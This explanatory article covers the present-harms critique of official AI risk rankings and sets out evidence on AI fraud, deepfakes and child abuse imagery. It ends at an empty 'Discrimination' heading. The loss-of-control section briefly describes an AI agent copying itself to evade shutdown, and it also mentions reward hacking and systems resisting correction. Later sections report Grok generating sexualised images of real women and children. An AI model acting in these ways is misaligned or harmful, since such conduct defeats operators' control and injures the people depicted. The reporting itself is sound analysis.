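# The present-harms critique of official AI risk priorities

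## What official assessments of AI danger are, and who disputes them

The present-harms critique holds that governments and international bodies have ranked the dangers of artificial intelligence in the wrong order. Since 2023 these bodies have published reports, declarations and rules that list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI beyond human control among the leading dangers. The critics, who come mostly from AI ethics research, civil rights organisations and labour groups, argue that officials neglect the everyday harm AI already does through fraud, faked images, discrimination and the treatment of workers. Many also make the *diversion claim*, that focusing on catastrophe diverts attention and money from people whom AI is hurting now.

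An *official assessment* is any report, mandate or rule in which a government or international body says which AI risks matter. Most recent ones deal with *general-purpose AI*, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots. A program that only scores loan applications is not general-purpose AI, so an assessment can exclude it before anyone has compared its dangers with those of other AI.

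Officials most often link mass harm from AI to three areas, the *catastrophe domains*. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The usual example is a chatbot that guides an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. The relevant measure here is *marginal risk*, the risk AI adds beyond what the same person could already do without it. Another domain is cyberattacks, such as intruders using an AI system to search a power company's software for a way in. The third is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, might copy itself to other machines while its operators try to shut it down.

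*Present harms* are damage from AI that somebody has already documented. They include fraud, for example when a father gets a call in his daughter's cloned voice asking for bail money. They also include *deepfakes*, which are realistic fabricated images, videos or recordings, as when a pupil uses an app to turn a classmate's holiday photo into a nude picture. A screening program that marks down women's job applications is a case of discrimination. Software can also harm workers, for example by setting a warehouse picker's pace and cutting her shifts when she falls behind, with no manager she can appeal to.

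### Five signs of a ranking

A *ranking* is the priority that an official assessment gives a risk. Officials rarely publish rankings as numbered lists, so readers must infer them from five signs: which risks the writers included, the order and space they gave each, what governments test AI systems for, what they fund, and what they require by law.

The first decision in an official assessment is which risks to include. It is also the easiest to overlook, because omitted risks don't appear in the text. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose its subject in advance. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of *frontier AI*, roughly the most capable models of the day. A contents page shows the order of the risks and the space each gets,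 but the two can suggest different priorities. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the summit, puts criminal uses such as fraud and fake intimate images first among the risks, with about five pages, and loss of control sixth, with about eight.

A government's AI testing can reflect different priorities from its other AI policy. At Bletchley, the United States announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Such an institute would probably not evaluate a loan-scoring program. But only days earlier, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI that included privacy standards.

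Funding is harder to interpret, since a government can promise support without naming a sum. Legal duties are probably the strongest sign of a government's priorities, because companies can ignore a warning in a report but not a statute. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable models, and other duties on the makers of software that screens job applicants. The duties on model makers concern *systemic risk*, which in EU law means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for risks from wide deployment across society, including job losses. Page counts and statutes can suggest different priorities, so a critic who cites one and an official who cites the other may both be right about the same government.

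### What governments signed at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, was the first document on AI risk that governments signed together. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it. It lists risks to rights as well as risks from frontier AI, so it does not fit the charge that governments forgot present harms.

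The signatories listed rights concerns first. They began with areas where AI is already used, such as housing, employment, education and justice, and went on to human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection, with a sentence about deceptive content. A longer paragraph then covers frontier risks, including deliberate misuse and difficulty keeping AI under control. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The frontier list omits chemical and nuclear weapons but includes disinformation, which frontier systems might amplify, so it overlaps slightly with the rights list.

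The commitments are less balanced than the lists. On rights, the governments welcomed work in existing forums and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing the issues. On frontier AI, they called a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent" and set their own agenda of identifying shared risks, building evidence about them, writing policies to match, and developing evaluations and testing tools. They also resolved to support a research network on frontier AI safety, without naming a sum. They made a general promise to cooperate on "the broad range of risks" but set no comparable agenda for it.

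Governments recognised both sets of risks, then planned their own next steps around one of them. This was not necessarily neglect. If human rights bodies and data protection authorities were already dealing with the risks to rights, it made sense to focus a new summit on risks that nobody was handling. A declaration alone cannot establish whether those bodies were dealing with them.

### The two groups of researchers

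*Catastrophic-risk researchers* argue that AI could cause mass death or permanent loss of human control, and that this risk needs priority now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this field, AI safety, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers translated this worry into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to collect its score without doing the task. The field was also strongly influenced by effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. Donors supported the field with hundreds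 of millions of dollars over a decade, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), funding nonprofits and grants to urge elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously.

*Present-harms critics* are the researchers and organisations who argue that official priorities neglect present harms. The academics among them come largely from AI ethics, which grew out of critical theory, research on algorithmic bias, and science and technology studies, the social study of how science and machines are made. Safety researchers tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose objective it was and to look for existing inequalities reflected in the data.

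The disagreement became a public quarrel in 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and people began describing it as ethics against safety. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes this caricature in order to argue against it. In the caricature, ethics people care about bias, think the technology is overhyped and blame society, while safety people care about extinction, believe the hype and see a technical problem. The paper thanks none of its reviewers by name and withholds some references because the debate was so heated.

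The labels "ethics" and "safety" are poor. Concern for future generations is also an ethical position, and defining "safety" as protection from extinction alone leaves out the harm to someone whom the police stop because of a biased system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. They acknowledge that people in the field often talk as though it were only about future catastrophes. The definition matters to them because it helps determine whom officials treat as an expert.

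Safety and ethics researchers still disagree when their views are described fairly. Bristow and colleagues suspect that the deepest disagreement is factual. Many safety researchers expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while many ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two fields also differ in values, as the safety agenda tends to prioritise the greatest number of people, including future people, and the ethics agenda those who are worst off. But researchers in both fields want regulation and fear that design mistakes made today will be hard to undo.

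Not everyone in the debate fits into two camps. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) had already identified a third, and Bristow and colleagues add open-source developers, security professionals, investors and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Party affiliation is also a poor guide to people's positions. A spokesman for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his cause had united Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders.

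Open conflict between AI ethics and AI safety is rare in the research literature. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields by how far each engages with the other field, and found that 95.4% do not seriously engage with it. Only 32 papers reject the other field's framing outright, and ethics papers do so about four times as often as safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%). The classification of borderline cases is uncertain, since the researchers' own scores matched the model's only moderately until they had read its reasons. But the error would have to be very large for open conflict to be common.

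Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. They also classed 51% of authors with two or more papers as mixed. Their method counts a paper as mixed if it contains even one keyword from the other field's list, so the 51% figure probably overstates how many people know both fields well.

Much safety research has nothing to do with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the most common concern was how models handle noisy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems resisting correction or rewriting their own code. The review's method favoured this result, because "robust" was one of the search terms and the review excluded the online forums where many catastrophic-risk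 researchers debate. Even so, a researcher's field is weak evidence of what that person thinks governments should do first.

### Present, certain, large

People on both sides often conflate three distinctions: whether a harm is present or future, certain or uncertain, and small or large. They then assume by default that present harms are certain and small, and that future harms are uncertain and huge. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found similar confusion in the field's own definitions, where one author had defined "near-term" by when a problem arises and "long-term" by how advanced the technology is. They proposed separate scales, with one for how advanced the AI is and another for when its consequences occur. These can differ, since injustice from today's simple algorithms could lead to inequality that lasts for generations.

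The default pairings work badly for AI-assisted cyberattacks, which belong to the catastrophe domains but are already happening. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses in which AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools. It is uncertain how much the AI adds and how bad an attack could become. These attacks belong with fraud when dangers are sorted by date and with engineered viruses when they are sorted by possible size.

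Mass unemployment fits neither the catastrophe domains nor a strict list of documented harms. It would be enormous, but it involves no weapon or runaway machine, and it lies mostly in the future, with its likelihood disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank extinction last among their worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The finding is a little easier to believe because it is awkward for the foundation's own cause.

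Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI for scams and for sexual images of others without their consent is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remain limited. The size of a harm can also be hard to judge. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford counts misinformation, disruption of work, bias and invasions of privacy among AI's "catastrophic risks to society", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). A wrong that looks minor in one job application is no longer minor if thousands of employers use the same program.

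When debaters merge the distinctions, they end up arguing about different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who share Bostrom's concern, replied that his argument had never depended on its coming soon. The survey covered when superhuman AI might arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that Bostrom and Etzioni really disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem already, and whether anyone could make progress on it.

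## What the critics claim

Critics of the official ranking wrote most of their best-known texts between March and November 2023, usually in reply to an event that had put catastrophe at the top of the agenda. The texts differ in emphasis and sometimes conflict, but their main argument is fairly stable. Critics returned to it in autumn 2026, after new warnings about extinction.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

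The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. They responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They wrote that AI is already doing real harm, and that the people and companies who put such systems to use are responsible for it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. On this view, the danger comes more from companies than from machines, and courts already have experience in holding companies to account.

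The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed them. Fox Business quoted this complaint at length in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

In June, the science journal Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of doomsday is itself harmful. The image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Such talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both effects could occur even if the danger of extinction were real.

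The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, joined two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group, in coordinating an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak about the Bletchley summit. More than 100 organisations backed it. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most, and they described harms "felt in the here and now", including dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan profiling by postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They thought the summit focused too much on speculation about remote risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules.

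Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers, among the signatories. The confederation's signature shows how widely organised labour backed the complaint, but not what its individual members think about AI. Sunak had defended the agenda in a speech a few days earlier, saying that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be so serious that the summit should focus on them.

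A smaller group of critics attended the summit. On 1 November seven organisations and five individual experts issued CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), citing a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then to add independent testing, legal liability and powers to punish companies. They called for action on "the full range of risks" and were less critical of concern about catastrophe than the open letter's signatories, perhaps because one of the twelve was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) introduces the same text and adds its own, sharper contrast with "narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models".

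Speaking in London the same day, US Vice President Kamala Harris described a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, and about the family of a young father jailed after a false facial recognition match. None of these cases meets Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Harris was asking governments to consider harms that ruin individual lives as well as these larger threats. She called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons profound threats "without question", and announced both the US AI Safety Institute and a $200 million commitment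 from ten philanthropies to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

Amnesty International was more critical of the governments. In *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, two of its researchers welcomed the declaration's language on rights but feared it was lip service, because the governments had not mentioned their existing obligations under human rights law. They also worried that Britain's new AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute) would focus on long-term risks and neglect present ones.

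Five ethicists in the United States, Canada and Britain published the fullest academic version of the critique the following spring. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) is named after the folk tale of an animal that feels something fall on its head and starts a stampede. But the ethicists ended by recommending a "wide-angle lens", taking existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

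### The case in 2026

The argument revived when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*) and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade.

Branko Marcetic considered the ensuing debate largely beside the point. His Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) retells a CNN report about a US military analyst who asked a chatbot for help with a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot invented parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off for an armed boarding before officials noticed the error. Marcetic concludes that AI is already dangerous, long before it becomes smarter than people,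 because it makes mistakes and people trust it too much.

The ship is an odd example of a present harm, since nobody was hurt. It is alarming because war might have followed, and catastrophic-risk researchers reason in much the same way. In Marcetic's other military example, a US strike killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls after personnel had reportedly cut hours of target selection to a few minutes, assuming that Palantir's Maven system would catch any errors.

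Other critics focused on the companies. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) declines to guess whether the executives calling for a slowdown believed their own warnings. Lennard argues that talk of extinction is convenient for them either way, at a time when the public is turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. This argument is easier to defend than an accusation of lying because it requires no knowledge of the executives' motives, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false.

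Gebru's position has changed little since 2023. In an interview for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she called claims of existential risk overblown and said the real story was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two days earlier, company leaders had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Gebru said they were lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

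The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that had signed the 2023 communiqué, has extended the argument to military policy. Its paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that speculation about existential risk, together with unproven claims of an arms race, is helping to justify the hurried use of military AI. The paper says such systems often fall short of the safety standards that engineers have long applied to nuclear systems.

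Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has pressed companies for better evidence. When Anthropic publicised the abilities of its model Mythos in April 2026, Khlaaf pointed out that the company had not compared it with existing automated security tools or given false-positive rates, according to a press summary from the institute. The missing comparison matters for judging marginal risk, because a model that finds flaws no better than existing tools adds little danger. The institute's *Press Archives* show that by November Khlaaf was distinguishing real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction. A critic can therefore doubt claims about extinction and still want rigorous testing for dangerous failures.

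### The argument in five claims

The case that runs through these texts has five parts:

1. Present harms are large and well documented (the *harm claim*).
2. Attention or resources given to catastrophe are taken from present harms (the diversion claim).
3. The evidence for catastrophe is weaker than the evidence for present harms (the *evidence claim*).
4. Governments should therefore give first place to certain harms that fall on people with little power (the *priority claim*).
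5. The current ranking serves the people and companies that helped shape it (the *power claim*).

All the critics above make the harm claim. They mostly support it by citing a range of cases, and seldom give a total for the harm. The DAIR authors come closest to making all five claims.

The diversion claim takes several forms. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a short version of their paper, that privacy and misinformation look inconsequential beside the end of humanity. The open letter's signatories were talking about an agenda and a guest list, which are limited in a way that public concern may not be. Another form of the claim concerns money. Jecker and colleagues note that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that longtermism favours moving resources from problems such as global poverty to preventing existential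 risk. His concession is about what longtermists recommend, so it cannot show how governments have spent their budgets.

Academics outside the campaign groups also make the diversion claim. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil argue that speculation about the worst possible outcome hinders regulation of current harms, and they want researchers to look instead at how institutions use AI and who controls it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* includes environmental damage among the harms and gives an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

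Critics defend the evidence claim on different grounds. Jecker and her co-authors quote Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, who wrote that nobody can consult actuarial statistics on AI catastrophe as they can on asteroid strikes. Richard Seymour objects to the theory itself, arguing in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat has. He says researchers see regular behaviour, call it a goal for convenience, and then treat the goal as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. A catastrophic-risk researcher could reply that a system that reliably acts to avoid being switched off is dangerous whatever anyone calls the cause. Yudkowsky's admission is harder to answer, but it shows only that the probability is hard to estimate, not that it is low.

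The claim that present harms should come first is a moral one, and critics often leave it implicit. Mitchell came close to stating it when she told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. The idea is that people who can safely wait should not decide which harms are addressed first. Several critics do not go as far as putting present harms first. Harris asked for the "full spectrum" of risks to be addressed, and Jecker and her co-authors want fairness to disadvantaged groups built into the transition to AI, alongside work on existential risk.

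The ethicists base the power claim on the ordinary definition of a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to bias someone's judgement. The bias can be unconscious, so the claim does not require bad faith, and Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. The DAIR authors were more suspicious of ideology and, in a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, tied the pause letter to a longtermist vision of enhanced "posthumans" colonising space. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, adds that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone, and that few asked where the estimates came from.

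People in the industry disagree about extinction risk, however, which complicates the claim that warnings of catastrophe serve its interests. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers, and has called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". By contrast, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Google vice president Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, warns that a focus on extinction may keep society from addressing today's dangers.

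### Which claims can fail

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, published three essays in September 2026 that show critics can accept some of the claims and reject others. Seymour calls extinction by AI a fantasy. Marcetic thinks a future superintelligence is worth worrying about but wants attention on the present. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks and argues that managing them means confronting the industry's concentrated power.

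Others agree with Lovely. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argues against letting private companies shape the future "whether or not" AI leads to extinction. Complaints about corporate power can therefore hold even if the evidence claim fails. They might even grow stronger, because a company that is risking everyone's lives needs more supervision than one that is only exaggerating the danger.

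The claim about power cannot settle the ranking by itself, because people with a stake in a ranking may still be right about it. Proof of self-interest is a reason to check the ranking independently. If the claim about power failed, the argument about present harms would be unaffected.

The critique also doesn't depend on the diversion claim, which Harris never used. Even if governments could study engineered viruses and biased hiring software without the two competing for staff, money or time, they might still neglect the software, and critics could still demand action. The critics would lose only their reason to object to the work on viruses.

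Most of the critique depends on the harm claim. If present harms were rare or minor, there would be little to divert attention from and no strong reason to put them first. But even if the harm claim is well supported, it does not establish the priority claim, because other harms could be larger. Critics also need a reason why the certainty of present harms, and the lack of power of the people affected, should matter more than the size of the harm.

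Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, attacked the argument at this point, replying to the Nature editorial that had ended by calling talk of existential risk unconstructive "fearmongering". They first rejected the idea that people cannot worry about two things at once. Then they argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They estimated that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggested that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species. By that standard, critics must show that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, and thin evidence of the risk does not show that. Connelly then directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director, so they too had an interest in the outcome. Their argument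 does not rebut the critics' claims about harm and power.

The communiqué offers a possible answer to the objection. Its signatories wrote that action on existing harms is "critical groundwork" for later risks, since a society without working laws and regulators now will be unprepared for those risks. This gives even someone who fears catastrophe most a reason to act early on present harms. The argument is stronger for some measures than for others. Independent testing and legal liability could carry over to more dangerous systems, but a ban on postcode profiling would not help against a virus.

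### Views that are easy to confuse with the critique

Some people reject talk of extinction because they expect AI to be wonderful. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, promises "the most magical age in human history" and warns that everyone with a story of doom is selling something. Seymour also calls the doom story a sales pitch, but thinks it distracts from real damage that AI is already doing. The critique depends on that damage, because without it the critics would have no present harms to rank.

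General scepticism about AI is closer to the critique, and the two often appear together. Sceptics say that AI works badly and that its makers exaggerate. Marcetic relies partly on this, since the chatbot in the ship case failed. But many present harms come from AI that works. Scammers can use a voice clone to defraud a father because it sounds like his daughter, and a better clone would help them defraud more people. As the technology improves, a case based on its faults will become harder to defend, while one based on fraud and deepfakes may get stronger.

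Opponents of regulation also complain about doomsday talk, but they think it encourages regulation, whereas Nature's editors thought it weakened the case. Spiked's *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023) blames an "apocalyptic and fatalist narrative" for fuelling a mass of new AI legislation. The timing gives this claim little support, since the European Union first proposed its AI law in April 2021, two years before the pause letter. Sunak, who built a summit around catastrophic risk, also said that same week that Britain would not rush to regulate.

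The critics want more legal control of AI. Amnesty's researchers asked for binding and enforceable rules. The communiqué's signatories rejected voluntary measures and wanted regulators to be able to impose sanctions. Gebru wants courts to apply existing laws to companies that she believes are trying to escape them.

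## Evidence on fraud, deepfakes, discrimination and harm to workers

Few people on either side dispute that criminals use AI to clone voices and pupils use it to make fake nudes of their classmates. It is much harder to say how common these harms are and how much of the damage would have happened without AI. If a pensioner loses her savings to a scammer who used a chatbot to write his messages, AI may have caused all of the loss, some of it or none. Researchers address this attribution problem for bioweapons by asking about marginal risk, meaning how much risk AI adds, and the same question applies to harms that have already happened.

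### Fraud

Scammers use AI to impersonate people and to hold many conversations at once. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. They were all deepfakes, and the employee sent the criminals about $25 million. Most AI scams are less elaborate. For example, a chatbot can chat with thousands of possible victims, wording each conversation differently so that nobody recognises a standard script.

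The best recent count is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the year's one million complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

Cloned voices account for little of the money lost. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Businesses lost about $30 million to AI-assisted messages and calls that seemed to come from a boss or another official. Investment scams account for $632 million, around 70% of the total. In some, a fake video of a celebrity or chief executive draws people into an "investment club" that takes their money.

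People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI complaints and reported 39% of the losses. Their share of losses from all internet crime was similar, at 37%, so AI does not seem to have much changed whom scammers hurt most.

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence, so the count would include a fake "AI trading robot" scam even if the criminals used no AI. It would also miss cases in which victims didn't realise AI was involved, such as a romance scam run by a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which participants mistook a chatbot's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. They add that embarrassment keeps many victims from reporting fraud.

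The FBI notes that losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, and takes this as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the figures would look the same if most of the scammers had not used AI. The published breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete, covering only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the $893 million in losses.

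The FBI's AI figures are too new to show a trend, because its comparison tables for older victims show that it did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024. The 26% rise in total internet crime losses in 2025 does not necessarily mean that AI is making things worse, since losses were growing faster before most people had heard of chatbots. They more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, then took three years to double again.

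The gangs behind the costliest scams could also use forced labour as a cheap alternative to AI. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia commit much of it, using trafficked people who are forced to work. Chatbots may help these gangs reach more victims or write better English, but nobody has measured how much AI adds to the fraud.

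British figures are also inconclusive. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, put payment fraud losses at £1.17 billion in 2024, almost the same as in 2023, although voice cloning was getting cheaper and better. It classifies cases by the type of deception, such as romance or purchase scams, so it has no total for AI-related fraud to compare with the FBI's. Losses may have stayed flat because AI adds little to fraud, or because banks stopped more attempts as scammers made more of them.

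### Deepfakes

Making a convincing fake nude used to take some skill. Now many tools are free or cheap, and a user needs only a photograph of the victim. This harm is much easier to attribute to AI than fraud is, because AI makes the harmful image itself. The difficulty is counting the images and the people in them.

For children, the most careful counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it taken down. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that IWF analysts assessed 4,586 AI-generated images in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse, 1% of the 449,298 abuse images they recorded. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI cases. The analysts placed 23% of the AI images in the most severe legal category, compared with 15% of the others.

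Calling AI-generated images of child abuse "fake" can mislead, because offenders often train their models on photographs of real victims. Analysts regularly see new images of children they already know from older material, and these children suffer again even though nobody has taken a new photograph of them.

The trend in AI-generated child sexual abuse material is hard to interpret. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) reports 3,440 AI videos in 2025, against 13 the year before. The foundation called this a 26,362% rise, but the percentage is so large mainly because there were so few videos in 2024. Images and videos together rose 14% to 8,029, according to the foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). These figures imply that the number of still images fell by roughly a third.

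Then it rose again. Analysts assessed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, which was 40% more than in the whole of 2025, as bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports. (The comparison uses a 2025 figure of 4,512, which Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives. With the foundation's own annual figure the rise is 38%.)

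Swings like these are a good reason not to treat the counts as a measure of how much material exists. The counts record what a team of analysts found and assessed, which depends partly on where they looked. They also don't measure the number of victims, because one offender may generate many images of the same child. Some AI images probably pass as photographs. The analysts used to recognise them by an airbrushed look, but in 2025 they saw many that were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary snapshots.

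Children's own reports are consistent with the 2026 count. Report Remove, a British service that helps young people get sexual images of themselves blocked online, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. The numbers are small, but they cover only children who knew about the image and asked for help, and many others will have done neither.

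Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. This is the best figure for the wider population and a better guide to prevalence than any count of files. However, it leaves out people who never found out, and it may include some who were wrong about how the images were made.

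The largest episode began at the end of December 2025 on the social network X, where the chatbot Grok has a public account that answers users' requests. After X introduced a feature for editing photographs, users asked Grok to undress women and children in real pictures, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

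Two organisations estimated how many of those images were sexual. The Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to detect sexual content, and journalists checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 1.8 million, or 41% of the posts, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its work on X, randomly sampled 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It judged 65% of them sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

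The centre also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the count was so small, chance alone could make that estimate about a fifth too high or too low.

The centre's figure of three million images is not a count of victims, because it includes any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. The centre could not tell which images were edits of real photographs or which had the subject's consent, as Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports. Some may show invented people, or users who wanted pictures of themselves in a bikini. But if only one in ten of the images in the Times's lower estimate showed a real woman who had not consented, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this material, hosted 43,000 videos at its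 peak in 2023.

The Grok episode is also unusually good evidence about causes, because researchers could see what happened when the company changed the product. X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) found that about half of the Grok images in its sample showed people in minimal clothing around New Year, and fewer than 10% did by 13 and 14 January. "Nudifying" apps existed before Grok and still do, so the demand was not new. X added a free tool inside a huge social network, and most of the extra harm there went away when the company limited it.

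Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual content in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation that month, and several governments have since tightened their laws.

### Discrimination

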